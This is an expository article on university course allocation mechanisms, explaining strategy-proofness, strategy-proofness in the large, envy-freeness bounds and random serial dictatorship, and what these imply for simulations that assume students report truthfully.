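# Strategy-proofness and strategy-proofness in the large in course allocation, and when simulations may assume truthful reports

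## The course allocation problem and what truthful reporting means

Course allocation is the assignment of seats in university courses to students when some courses have fewer seats than students who want them. More than 6,500 undergraduate institutions in the United States do this every term, for nearly twenty million students, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2024). Harvard Business School distributes roughly 9,000 elective seats a year among about 900 second-year students, according to *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010). Market design is the field of economics that designs rules for deciding who gets what in such problems. Nearly all these rules use students' reported preferences, and under some of them a student can get a better result by misreporting. This is a problem for universities, and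 also for researchers who test the rules on simulated students, because they have to decide what the simulated students will report.

An ordinary market would ration popular courses by price. Universities rule this out because few people would accept a system that sold the best class places to richer students, a point made in the market-design blog post *Course allocation, by Eric Budish* (2009). The ban also covers private sales. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2008) mentions administrators who punished students for trading course seats for real money. Some schools give students points or tokens instead, but these have no value outside the allocation, so students gain nothing from points left unspent at the end.

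The other difficulty is that each student wants several courses at once. Children are also assigned to schools without money, but each child needs only one place. The courses in a student's schedule must not meet at the same time or require prerequisites she lacks, and they must add up to a reasonable workload for the term.

### Courses, schedules and what students want

Budish's model has a set of students, a set of courses, and a whole-number capacity for each course. Each student has a list of permissible schedules, which excludes any with timetable clashes or courses she is not eligible to take. An allocation gives every student one schedule, and it is feasible if every schedule is permissible and no course goes over capacity. In the basic model all students have an equal claim to the seats, but many colleges favour students who are close to graduation or majoring in the department.

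Each student has private preferences over schedules. Budish assumes that she knows them perfectly and that she cares only about her own schedule, not, for example, about whether a friend gets into the same class. Both assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues note in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) that many students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst sign up for more courses than they mean to keep because they have not yet made up their minds. These students do not yet have settled preferences to report truthfully.

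Preferences over schedules can be much more complicated than a ranking of courses. Two courses are complements if having both is worth more to a student than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, built to allocate its courses. It gives the example of entrepreneurship and venture capital, which one student wants to take together, while another wants either of them but would find the second a waste of a slot. Students at the Technical University of Munich, the setting of *Assigning Course Schedules* (2018), also cared about how their courses were spread across the week.

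A common simplification is to assume that students have responsive preferences. This means that, whatever courses are already in her schedule, a student choosing between two others would rather add the one she ranks higher on its own, and she would add a course to a free slot exactly when she prefers that course to nothing. The assumption excludes complements and most kinds of substitutes. Budish and Cantillon defend it for Harvard Business School, arguing that the school designed its electives to avoid overlap and interdependence. It would be much harder to defend for an undergraduate degree full of paired lectures and laboratory sections.

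Even when preferences are responsive, a student's ranking of courses does not fully determine her ranking of schedules. Suppose a student takes two courses and ranks four of them A, B, C, D. Responsiveness implies that she ranks {A, B} first, {A, C} second, {B, D} fifth and {C, D} last. But she could prefer either {A, D} or {B, C} to the other, depending on how much she cares about getting A. With more courses and longer schedules, more comparisons are left undetermined.

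### Mechanisms, reports and types

A mechanism is a rule that assigns seats based on what students submit, possibly using a lottery. A student's submission is called her report, and her true preferences over schedules are called her type. A mechanism is direct if the possible reports are the possible types, so each student reports a full set of preferences, which may differ from her true ones.

No university collects reports that complete, because 300 courses taken five at a time give nearly twenty billion combinations, before excluding those with timetable clashes. Schools ask for simpler reports instead. Harvard students rank individual courses, while Wharton students score each course from 0 to 100 and may add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair. The Wharton team considered adjustments for sets of three or more but decided that the gain was not worth the extra complexity. Bissias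 and colleagues, whose survey showed seniors an average of 82 courses, asked students only to rate each course, leaving out bundles to spare them the effort.

Under a direct mechanism, a truthful report is the student's type, but under a restricted language it can only be the most accurate description of her type that the language permits. A Wharton student who wants three particular courses only if she gets all three cannot express that with scores for courses and pairs, so even an honest report will be inaccurate.

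Because mechanisms often break ties at random, a student usually faces a lottery, which is a set of possible schedules, each with a probability. To compare lotteries, economists give each type a utility function, which assigns a number to every schedule, and assume that the student prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Unlike a ranking, these numbers determine whether she would take an even chance of her favourite schedule over the certainty of her second favourite.

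### Strategy-proofness

A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a best choice for every student, at any market size, whatever the others report. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, write the condition as an inequality. For every number of students $n$, every true type $t_i$, every alternative report $t'_i$ and every combination $t_{-i}$ of reports by the other students,

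$$u_{t_i}\left[\Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i})\right] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}\left[\Phi^n_i(t'_i, t_{-i})\right].$$

Here $\Phi^n_i$ is the lottery over schedules that student $i$ receives when there are $n$ students, and $u_{t_i}$ is her expected utility from it. The left side is her expected utility from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her expected utility from reporting type $t'_i$ instead. Both sides use the same utility function because a false report changes her schedule but not her tastes.

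The inequality uses "greater than or equal to", so a false report need not harm the student, and many do not. The inequality must also hold for every combination of reports. If one student could gain even a little utility by lying, in one improbable configuration of everyone else's reports, the mechanism is not strategy-proof. Azevedo and Budish consider this requirement extremely strict. They propose a weaker standard, strategy-proofness in the large, which requires only that the possible gain vanish as the market grows.

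Budish distinguishes two ways a mechanism can reward misreporting. A student's opportunity set is the set of schedules she could get, given everyone else's reports. Truthful reporting is always best if her report never changes that set and a truthful report always gets her the schedule she likes most within it. If the first condition fails, she can change the set, for example by holding back demand for a course so that its price in tokens falls. One student among 1,700 seldom has much influence of this kind. If the second condition fails, a truthful report can get her a schedule she likes less than another in her set. The second failure is worse because adding more students doesn't fix it.

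Strategy-proofness is a stronger requirement than truthful reporting being a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no student gains by changing only her own report. Truthful reporting by everyone can meet this condition even under a mechanism that is not strategy-proof. A student then gains nothing by misreporting while the others are truthful, but she may gain once some of them misreport. The mechanism may also have other equilibria in which most students misreport.

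The other standard property is Pareto efficiency. An assignment is Pareto efficient if no reassignment helps one student without hurting another. If two students would both gain by swapping courses, for example, the assignment is inefficient. Efficiency can be judged after the lottery, on the assignment it produced, or before it, on the chances each student faced. The first is the weaker requirement. Both depend on students' true preferences, but a mechanism uses only reported ones, so a mechanism that is efficient when students report truthfully can be inefficient when they misreport. Under some further technical conditions, the only mechanisms for assigning course schedules that are both efficient and strategy-proof are dictatorships, in which one student chooses her entire schedule before the next chooses anything.

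### Why designers want it

Azevedo and Budish list four reasons for the appeal of strategy-proof mechanisms. The first is robustness. Under other mechanisms, a student's best report depends on her beliefs about the other students, such as how popular a course is, how high they will rank it, and whether they expect her to rank it high too. If those beliefs are wrong, the outcome differs from what the designer predicted. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, truthful reporting is best whatever the others report, so her best report doesn't depend on her beliefs about them.

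This makes participating simpler, because students need not find out what their classmates plan to do and the registrar can give them all the same short advice. Students still have to work out what they want, which is hard with several hundred courses.

The third reason is fairness, in a limited sense. Students who lack the information or skill to manipulate the mechanism are at no disadvantage to those who have both. Schedules can still be unequal, because a strategy-proof mechanism can leave the student who draws the last lottery number with the courses nobody else wanted.

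Truthful reports are also useful data. Budish and colleagues point out that a school that can trust its students' reports learns which courses, time slots and instructors they like. If students exaggerate their interest in courses that fill up fast, a dean who uses the reports to decide which sections to add may add the wrong ones.

The second and fourth of these benefits, and much of the third, depend on students knowing that truthful reporting is safe. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), a survey of the problem, notes that making a mechanism incentive-compatible in theory is often not enough, because participants have to see for themselves that it is.

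### Whether lying pays, and whether students lie

Whether students can gain by misreporting their preferences is a property of the mechanism, which a theorist can establish with a proof or a counterexample, without data on students. Finding out whether students actually report truthfully requires evidence of their true preferences from a source other than their reports, and such evidence is rare. Budish and Cantillon could compare surveys of Harvard Business School students with their official submissions. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by paying subjects according to the place they receive, which fixes their preferences in advance.

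Whether a student can gain by misreporting and whether she does misreport are questions that often have different answers. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, found that most parents in their experiment misreported under a mechanism in which misreporting can never help. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, collected evidence of the same behaviour from real markets in several countries. A student may also report honestly when misreporting would help her, out of scruple or because she has not noticed the opportunity. A profitable manipulation is a misreport that raises the student's expected utility, measured by her true preferences. A reporting mistake is a departure from those preferences, through error or misunderstanding, that gains her nothing.

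Someone building a simulation faces both questions at once. Bissias and colleagues converted each surveyed student's ratings into numbers between 0 and 1, treated each number as the probability that the student wants the course, and drew artificial students who resemble the real ones without copying them. They then compared four mechanisms, including one in which students take turns picking a course. The researcher knows an artificial student's preferences exactly, having created them, but still has to choose what she reports under each mechanism.

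Theory predicts what a well-informed, self-interested student would submit, and therefore whether truthful reporting is a reasonable starting assumption. Behavioural evidence shows how far, and in which direction, actual students depart from that prediction. If students can gain by misreporting and know it, a simulation that assumes truthful reports misrepresents their behaviour. If they cannot gain but misreport anyway, the simulation is consistent with their incentives but still gets their behaviour wrong, and how much this matters depends on whether the mistakes change anyone's schedule.

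The same questions arise over the data used in the simulation. Reports that students submitted under a manipulable mechanism are a poor guide to what they wanted, and a researcher who treats them as true preferences when simulating a new mechanism carries over the distortion. Kornbluth and Kushnir instead estimated preferences from the final enrolments of 6,023 students in 756 courses. Enrolments are also biased, because 11.2 percent of the courses were at or above capacity and some students were presumably enrolled in their second choice. The Massachusetts survey did not affect which courses students got, so they had no reason to lie but perhaps less reason to answer carefully. Every course had the lowest rating by default, and 109 respondents gave their year of study but rated no courses.

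## Strategy-proofness in the large: definition, proof and limits

Azevedo and Budish first circulated strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), a weaker alternative to strategy-proofness, in 2011 and published it in 2019. SP-L relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways. Students may gain from lying, as long as the gain is negligible once there are enough students. And a student judges her report against a probability distribution of the other students' reports, since she can't know the reports themselves. Students drawn at random for a simulation are in roughly this position, so SP-L is directly relevant to whether the simulation may assume they report truthfully.

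### The definition

The set of types is finite and, like the list of possible schedules, stays fixed as the number of students, $n$, grows. In the course examples, the number of seats grows in proportion to $n$, so each course always has room for the same fraction of the students. The mechanism must be anonymous, meaning that a student's outcome depends only on her own report and on how many students submitted each possible report.

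Now let $m$ be a probability distribution over types, and suppose that each of the other $n-1$ students draws a report from $m$ independently. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. A student who reports $t_i$ can then expect

$$\phi^n(t_i, m) \;=\; \sum_{t_{-i}} \Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \cdot \Pr(t_{-i} \mid m).$$

For each combination $t_{-i}$ of reports that the others might submit, the sum takes the lottery $\Phi^n_i$ that the mechanism would give her and weights it by that combination's probability. This is the interim allocation function, "interim" because she knows her own preferences but has not seen anyone else's report. Its value is a lottery over schedules that combines the mechanism's tie-breaking with her uncertainty about her classmates' reports.

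Next let $n$ go to infinity. If the lotteries settle down, call their limit $\phi^\infty(t_i, m)$. The mechanism is SP-L if, for every true type $t_i$, every alternative report $t'_i$ and every full-support distribution $m$,

$$u_{t_i}\left[\phi^\infty(t_i, m)\right] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}\left[\phi^\infty(t'_i, m)\right].$$

A distribution has full support if it gives every type a positive probability. For a university of finite size, the condition means that for any full-support distribution $m$ and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a number of students $n_0$ beyond which no student can gain more than $\delta$ by misreporting. The threshold $n_0$ can differ between distributions, so a mechanism could meet the tolerance with 500 students under one pattern of demand and need 50,000 under another.

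A mechanism that fails the condition is manipulable in the large. Showing this requires only one full-support distribution against which some lie still benefits the student who tells it, however many students there are.

### Price taking

Azevedo and Budish use a coin to explain why the others' reports have to be random. In 101 tosses of a fair coin, a given toss decides the majority only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 percent of the time. With 10,001 tosses the chance is about 0.8 percent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the number of tosses grows. If the other tosses were instead multiplied by exact copying, so that they were always half heads and half tails, the single toss would decide the majority however many there were.

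Whether a course fills early or late depends on how many students ask for it, and in a large random group one student's request almost never changes this. She is then a price taker, meaning that she treats course prices as unaffected by her own report. Some mechanisms have no prices but have statistics that work like prices. In the probabilistic serial mechanism, for example, students accumulate probability shares of their favourite remaining object at equal speed, and the time at which each object runs out acts as its price.

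SP-L therefore allows lies that help a student only by moving prices, the milder of the two failures Budish distinguished, but rules out lies that help even a price taker. Lies that help a price taker require very little information, since a student only has to know roughly which courses are popular. Wharton used the price-taking argument in its 2013 training slides for Course Match, which told students, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

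SP-L is a meaningful requirement in course allocation because a student with no influence on prices can still influence her own schedule. In an election, everyone gets the same result and a single vote hardly ever changes it, so every anonymous voting rule is SP-L. Azevedo and Budish therefore offer a slightly stricter version, which also requires a truthful report to be strictly better than at least one misreport for at least one distribution. All the mechanisms they classify as SP-L satisfy it.

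### Between two older standards

SP-L falls between two earlier relaxations of strategy-proofness for large markets, which differ in what a student is assumed to know about the other students.

| Standard | Truth must be a best report against | Gain from lying that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | every combination of the others' reports, at any size | none |
| Approximate strategy-proofness, ex post | every combination of the others' reports, in a large market | small |
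| SP-L | random draws from every full-support distribution, in a large market | small |
| Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility | random draws from the one distribution that everyone knows to be true, in a large market | small |

An auction of identical units in which all winners pay the same market-clearing price illustrates the difference between the ex post standard and SP-L. Suppose the seller offers two units per bidder, and one bidder knows that all the others will ask for two units at 100 dollars each. If she asks for one unit instead of two, supply exceeds demand and the price falls from 100 dollars to zero. This works even with a million bidders, so the auction fails the ex post standard at every size. It is still SP-L because the manipulation depends on her knowing the others' exact reports.

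Full support excludes some subtler versions of the same trick. If half the others are likely to bid 100 dollars and half 200, all for two units, the bidder is uncertain about their reports but can still collapse the price with high probability, because her uncertainty concerns a part of the demand curve that doesn't affect the price. Azevedo and Budish consider such manipulations unrealistic because they require extremely detailed information, and they adopt full support as a simple way to exclude them. The assumption is sometimes stronger than necessary. If the others each want four units, at 100 or 25 dollars with equal chance, full support fails, but the price will be one or the other and she can't meaningfully affect which.

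Nearly every mechanism that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L would fail the ex post standard. Probabilistic serial is the only exception.

Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is weaker than SP-L because it requires truthful reporting to be nearly optimal only when everyone has the right beliefs. Under SP-L, a student in a large market loses almost nothing by being honest even if she is wrong about what her classmates want. The same holds if she is unsure, for example about whether a new lecturer's course will be unpopular or heavily oversubscribed. For each scenario there is a market size beyond which lying gains her less than $\delta$, so in any market larger than both sizes, lying gains her less than $\delta$ whichever scenario occurs. If working out a strategic report takes any fixed amount of effort, the gain is too small to justify it in a large enough market.

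### Why freedom from envy is enough

The SP-L inequality cannot be checked one distribution at a time, but Azevedo and Budish found that it follows from envy-freeness, which is much easier to verify. A mechanism is envy-free if, whatever the reports, no student prefers another student's lottery over schedules to her own.

Suppose a student of type $t$ is thinking of reporting $t'$. Write $\hat\mu$ for the shares of the various types among all the reports, hers included. Because the mechanism is anonymous, her lottery depends only on her report and on $\hat\mu$, so write it as $\Phi(t \mid \hat\mu)$. The 2016 version of the paper by Azevedo and Budish contains a full proof, which splits her expected gain from the lie into two sums:

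$$\underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu} \Pr(\hat\mu \mid t)\,\Big(u_t[\Phi(t' \mid \hat\mu)] - u_t[\Phi(t \mid \hat\mu)]\Big)}_{\text{envy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu} \Big(\Pr(\hat\mu \mid t') - \Pr(\hat\mu \mid t)\Big)\,u_t[\Phi(t' \mid \hat\mu)]}_{\text{influence}}$$

The envy term is her gain from receiving the lottery of a type-$t'$ student while the overall shares stay the same. It is never positive in an envy-free mechanism. The influence term is her gain from the change her switch makes to the distribution of $\hat\mu$.

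The influence term shrinks for the same reason as in the coin example. The two probabilities of any given $\hat\mu$ are related by

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat\mu \mid t')}{\Pr(\hat\mu \mid t)} \;=\; \frac{\hat\mu(t')/m(t')}{\hat\mu(t)/m(t)}.$$

Say that each of the two types has a probability of 10 percent, and that 10.5 percent of the reports turn out to be $t'$ and exactly 10 percent $t$. The ratio is 1.05, so this outcome is 5 percent likelier if she lied than if she told the truth. In a large random crowd the actual shares seldom stray far from the expected ones, so for nearly every outcome that is at all likely the ratio is close to 1. Typical deviations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the influence term. The proof measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and on that scale the gain from lying in an envy-free mechanism is at most

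$$C \cdot n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is any positive number, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$ and the distribution $m$ but not on $n$.

### Envy after a lottery

Many mechanisms are not envy-free. In a random serial dictatorship, for example, students choose in an order set by randomly drawn numbers, and the last to choose may well envy the first. But no student envies someone who drew a worse number, since she chose earlier and could have taken the same courses. A mechanism with this property is envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB), and Azevedo and Budish prove that EF-TB also implies SP-L.

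This takes an extra step, because the envy term can now be positive. By anonymity, the envy that type $t$ feels towards type $t'$ before the draw equals the average envy between the two groups of students over all possible draws. If the lottery numbers are divided into $K$ equal bands, a type-$t$ student in any band likes her own schedule at least as much as that of any type-$t'$ student in the band below. Type $t$ as a group can therefore be worse off only if the other group drew more than its share of good numbers, or because of the type-$t'$ students in the top band, who have no band above them. The proof shows that the two effects together add up to at most $3/K$ as long as the share of each group in every band is within $1/K^2$ of $1/K$.

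The number of bands that condition allows depends on the size of the groups. In a group of $N$ students the shares fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $1/K^2$ can be about that small, and $K$ can rise to roughly $N^{1/4}$. Average envy then falls like $N^{-1/4}$, more slowly than the influence term, and the bound for an EF-TB mechanism becomes $C \cdot n^{-1/4+\varepsilon}$.

Ignoring $\varepsilon$, 16 times as many students cut the bound to a quarter for an envy-free mechanism and to a half for an EF-TB mechanism. A school with 900 students, the size of Harvard's second-year class, would have to grow to 14,400 to halve its EF-TB bound. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many students for an envy-free mechanism and 10,000 times as many for an EF-TB mechanism. These are upper bounds, and the true gain from misreporting can fall faster. Azevedo and Budish cite a 2010 proof by Fuhito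 Kojima and Mihai Manea that under probabilistic serial the gain is exactly zero in a large enough finite market.

Letting seniors choose before juniors breaks the anonymity assumption, because the mechanism then treats identical reports differently. The *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) extends the theorem to this case. The mechanism sorts students into a fixed number of groups, and EF-TB has to hold only within each group. A junior may envy seniors, but she can't exploit this because she can't report that she is a senior.

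### The classification as a claim about practice

Checking for envy is now enough to show that a mechanism is SP-L, and one example is enough to show that it is manipulable in the large. Azevedo and Budish used both methods to sort mechanisms that are not strategy-proof into these two groups.

| Problem | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of several identical units | Pay-as-bid | Uniform-price |
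| One object per person | Boston mechanism, adaptive Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial, Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Several objects per person | Bidding points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), generalized Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Two-sided matching | Priority match | Deferred acceptance |
| Other | | Walrasian mechanism, double auctions |

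Winners in a pay-as-bid auction pay whatever they bid, while in a uniform-price auction they all pay the same price. The Boston mechanism gives each school's seats first to the students who ranked it first. A Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket gives everyone the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of obtaining each object. In A-CEEI, the basis for Wharton's Course Match, students buy whole schedules with nearly equal budgets. A Walrasian mechanism finds competitive prices for traders who bring their own goods. The reasons for classifying each course and school mechanism as we do are in the sections on those mechanisms.

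Azevedo and Budish claim that, in large markets, whether a mechanism is SP-L predicts problems better than whether it is strategy-proof. For every mechanism in the table's manipulable column, they cite evidence that real participants misreport and that this harms efficiency or fairness. In government bond sales, for instance, researchers found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions and negligible underbidding in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders. Neither format is strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness could not have predicted the difference.

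The pattern is striking, but it rests on about a dozen mechanisms, and researchers tend to look for manipulation where theory predicts that it benefits the participant. Azevedo and Budish call the record of SP-L mechanisms positive but incomplete. They therefore suggest treating SP-L as necessary for a good design in a large market, but leave open whether it is sufficient, since that depends on whether the market is large enough. The classification also covers only beneficial misreports, not reporting mistakes.

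### The construction theorem

A designer might accept a manipulable mechanism if its results were good enough. Some economists have defended the Boston mechanism on these grounds, arguing that when families misreport optimally, students can end up better off than under deferred acceptance. This defence depends on families reaching the equilibrium, which requires them to know a lot about one another. Azevedo and Budish use their construction theorem to show how to get approximately the same results from truthful reports.

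Start with a mechanism $\Phi^n$ that has an equilibrium for every full-support distribution of types. Let $\sigma^*(t_i, \mu)$ be what a student of type $t_i$ submits in the equilibrium for distribution $\mu$. The new mechanism asks each student for her type, works out the shares $\hat\mu$ of the reported types, and then runs the old mechanism with a proxy playing for each student:

$$\Psi^n(t) \;=\; \Phi^n\big(\sigma^*(t_1, \hat\mu), \ldots, \sigma^*(t_n, \hat\mu)\big).$$

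In a one-round version of the Boston mechanism, where each student applies to a single school, the proxy would apply to the school with the highest expected value for its student. Suppose the equilibrium for the reported types gives applicants a 30 percent chance at school A and a 60 percent chance at school B. For a student who values A at 1 and B at 0.4, the proxy applies to A, since 0.30 is more than 0.24. For one who values A at 1 and B at 0.7, it applies to B, since 0.42 is more than 0.30. The second student truthfully reports that she prefers A, and the proxy makes the strategic choice to apply to B for her.

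Truth remains a student's best report even if other students lie. Their proxies act as if the lies were true, so she faces the equilibrium for the reported shares, and her own proxy plays the best response to it. Roger Myerson's 1979 construction also turns an equilibrium into truthful reporting, but in his the designer has to know the distribution of types beforehand, and truth is best only if the others are truthful too.

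The theorem requires equilibrium outcomes to change continuously with students' beliefs, so that a slight change in beliefs never causes a jump in who gets what. Azevedo and Budish call this a substantial assumption, and both kinds of bond auction violate it. A weaker version of the theorem allows isolated jumps. Azevedo and Budish checked the continuity condition for the one-round Boston mechanism, which is simpler than the versions that cities use. They also concede that students might find a proxy mechanism opaque and struggle to report utilities rather than rankings, and that the gains over deferred acceptance may be small.

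They conclude that choosing a mechanism that is manipulable in the large is "a preventable design mistake". The argument is fairly complete for the Boston mechanism, but for course allocation the conclusion depends more on the fact that two SP-L mechanisms, A-CEEI and the generalized pseudomarket, already exist than on the theorem.

### The number of types

The main objection is to the assumption that the set of types is fixed and finite. In course allocation, a type includes a ranking of whole schedules. Four courses taken two at a time give six schedules, which a student can rank in 720 ways. Fifty courses taken five at a time give 2,118,760 schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has about 12.5 million digits. Azevedo and Budish's types also include how much a student prefers one schedule to another.

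The convergence argument averages over students who submit the same report, so it needs many students of every type. The explicit inequality in the 2016 proof limits one type's envy of another to less than 1, the largest gain possible on the scale, only when about 2,700 students report each of the two types. A more careful proof could lower this figure, but when there are more types than students, most types have no students. The construction theorem has the same weakness, since the proxies rely on the reported shares converging to values near the true ones.

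Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) write in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that the formal convergence results are meaningless until the number of students is doubly exponential in the number of courses. This is because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of courses, and the number of possible rankings grows exponentially with the number of schedules. They add that simpler reporting languages don't solve the problem. If students only sort 50 courses into four grades, there are still about $10^{30}$ possible reports. The criticism carries some weight because Eric Budish is an author of both papers.

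A bound too loose to rule out any gain is still compatible with very small gains. Under a mechanism with prices, a student's report matters through its effect on the prices of 50 courses, and the idea that she can hardly move those prices does not depend on anyone else sharing her exact ranking. A sharper theorem might use this. Azevedo and Budish suggest extending SP-L to infinite sets of types with a notion of which types are close to one another, so that the argument could rely on similar students instead of identical ones.

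No general rule says how large a market has to be. Convergence proofs often involve slow rates or big constants, so they rarely show whether 1,000 participants is a large market. The one notable exception Azevedo and Budish know of is the double auction, where under simple assumptions six buyers and six sellers are enough to come within one percent of full efficiency. For course allocation, the evidence has to come from computation. Budish and colleagues searched for profitable lies using real data from three schools, and found few or none at two of them and a simple one at the third.

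### A guarantee for the reports that students actually submit

SP-L also guarantees only that truthful reporting is nearly optimal on average over the reports a student's classmates might submit. Truthful reporting could still be much worse for her than misreporting, given the reports they actually submit. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (November 2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, prove a guarantee that covers the realized reports, but the mechanism must be given roughly what those reports will be in advance.

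The designer first specifies a reference economy, meaning the share of each type in the population and the number of seats per student. For that economy she finds an assignment that is envy-free and efficient, and weights on the types' utilities such that the assignment maximizes the weighted total. Once students submit their reports, the mechanism takes all the feasible assignments that maximize the total under the same weights and mixes them into the lottery closest to the reference assignment.

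The lottery has to be over complete assignments, because separate lotteries for each student may be impossible to carry out together even if they respect course capacities on average. Suppose two students share three courses with one seat each, and each student has an equal chance of getting nothing, courses 1 and 2, courses 2 and 3, or courses 1 and 3. On average, every course has exactly one taker. But any two of these pairs overlap, so at most one student can get two courses, while the lotteries require an average of 1.5 students with two courses.

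Let $e$ be the distance between the reference economy and the actual one, in type shares and in seats per student. If $e$ is small and there are enough students, nobody can gain more than

$$C\left(e + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

by misreporting. The other students may be lying, as long as their reports, together with her truthful one, stay close to the reference economy. When the match is exact, 16 times as many students cut the bound to a sixteenth. In practice the match won't be exact. If students' types are random draws from the reference population, the chance that the shares miss by more than 0.1 is at most $1/(0.01\,n)$, which comes to about 6 percent for 1,600 students. The typical miss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bound then shrinks no faster than the one Azevedo and Budish give for envy-free mechanisms.

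Echenique and colleagues present the result as having a stronger guarantee than SP-L but a narrower scope. A university would have to forecast the distribution of preferences, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the forecast were badly wrong. The result also applies only to the mechanism they construct, whereas EF-TB can be used to show that existing mechanisms are SP-L. In their course allocation example, every seat is filled and all students choose from the same list of admissible schedules, so the model leaves out prerequisites that only some students have met.

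The objection about types applies to it too. The set of types is again finite, and the proof requires the number of students to be at least four divided by the population share of the rarest type. With 1,600 students, the proof therefore allows at most 400 types, and fewer if the types are not equally common.

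## Random serial dictatorship: strategy-proof at any size

These doubts about market size and the number of types do not apply to random serial dictatorship (RSD), which is strategy-proof for any number of students. The university puts its students in a random order. The first student takes her favourite schedule, the next takes her favourite among the schedules that the remaining seats allow, and so on until everyone has chosen. As Kornbluth and Kushnir explain, each student is a dictator only in the sense that on her turn she can have any schedule she wants from the seats that are left.

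Many universities use something close to random serial dictatorship. Kornbluth and Kushnir name eight leading American ones, including Princeton, Duke and Columbia, where students choose in order of seniority, with ties broken at random, and some seats in each course are reserved for particular majors or colleges. Bissias and colleagues report that the University of Massachusetts Amherst also uses a version.

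### Why no student gains by lying

Let $\pi$ be an order of the students, and let $B_i(\pi, t_{-i})$ be the set of schedules still open to student $i$ when her turn comes. This set depends on who is ahead of her and what they take. Her own report affects neither. Write $\text{best}_t(B)$ for the schedule in $B$ that a student of type $t$ likes most. Then for every order, every true type $t_i$ and every false report $t'_i$,

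$$u_{t_i}\big[\text{best}_{t_i}(B_i)\big] \;\ge\; u_{t_i}\big[\text{best}_{t'_i}(B_i)\big],$$

because both schedules come from the same set and the one on the left is her favourite in it. With $n$ students there are $n!$ equally likely orders, so her lottery is the average

$$\Phi^n_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \;=\; \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \text{best}_{t_i}\big(B_i(\pi, t_{-i})\big).$$

*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) gives the same formula for the case where each person receives one object. Averaging the inequality over all orders yields the condition that defines strategy-proofness, for any $n$ and any reports by the others.

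Reporting truthfully is best for a student under every possible order, so she would have no reason to change her report even if she learned her lottery number in advance. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because for any given schedule, a truthful report gives her at least as high a chance as any other report of getting a schedule she likes at least as much.

The proof does not depend on the order being random, so choosing by seniority is also strategy-proof, even with reserved seats, as long as the university fixes the reservations before it sees any choices. The order is drawn at random for fairness, so that students with the same preferences have the same chances.

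### What the proof takes for granted

The argument assumes that the mechanism can find a student's favourite schedule among those still available, which generally requires students to report preferences over schedules. In the version that Budish and Cantillon analyse, students rank single courses, and each receives the highest-ranked ones that still have seats. These rankings are enough if preferences are responsive and the only limit is on the number of courses, because a student's top remaining courses then always make up the best remaining schedule.

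Strategy-proofness fails when courses are complements. Suppose a student can take two courses and wants entrepreneurship and venture capital together, but neither without the other. She ranks them at the top, followed by marketing and finance. If venture capital is full, the mechanism gives her entrepreneurship and marketing, but she would prefer marketing and finance. If she expected venture capital to fill, she should have ranked entrepreneurship last.

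Timetable conflicts can cause the same problem even when preferences are responsive. Suppose a student ranks four courses A, B, C, D and can take two, but A is a long seminar that overlaps both B and C. A mechanism that works down her list gives her A and D. Under responsive preferences, she may still prefer B and C to A and D, in which case she gains by moving A to the bottom of her list. This can't happen if every course occupies one of a fixed set of non-overlapping time slots.

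In live registration, a student who logs on at her appointed time sees which seats are left and chooses the best schedule herself, so she never has to write down her preferences or think about what her classmates might do. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof when participants can see that being truthful is best without having to predict what others will do. *Assigning Course Schedules* cites a proof by Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan that RSD is the only mechanism without money that is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric.

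Small changes to the procedure can make it no longer strategy-proof. Some universities, such as UCLA, register students in two passes and limit the number of courses they may take in the first. A student there would often benefit from using her first pass on courses that fill quickly and leaving a favourite that never fills for the second. If a college let students trade an early place in course registration for a late place in the dormitory lottery, a student's report would affect her place in the order, and the proof would no longer apply.

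Strategy-proofness also requires that students care only about the schedule they get. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023) suggest that people may enjoy the same object more if they ranked it higher. Such a student might prefer to put a course she expects to get at the top of her list, so that she can feel she got her first choice. If so, a truthful report may not be her best one, even in RSD.

### The impossibility theorems

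Under some technical conditions, dictatorships are the only mechanisms that are both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, which limits the search for a strategy-proof mechanism that spreads the good courses more evenly than RSD does. The most important condition is nonbossiness, which means that if a student changes her report without changing her own schedule, everyone else's schedule also stays the same.

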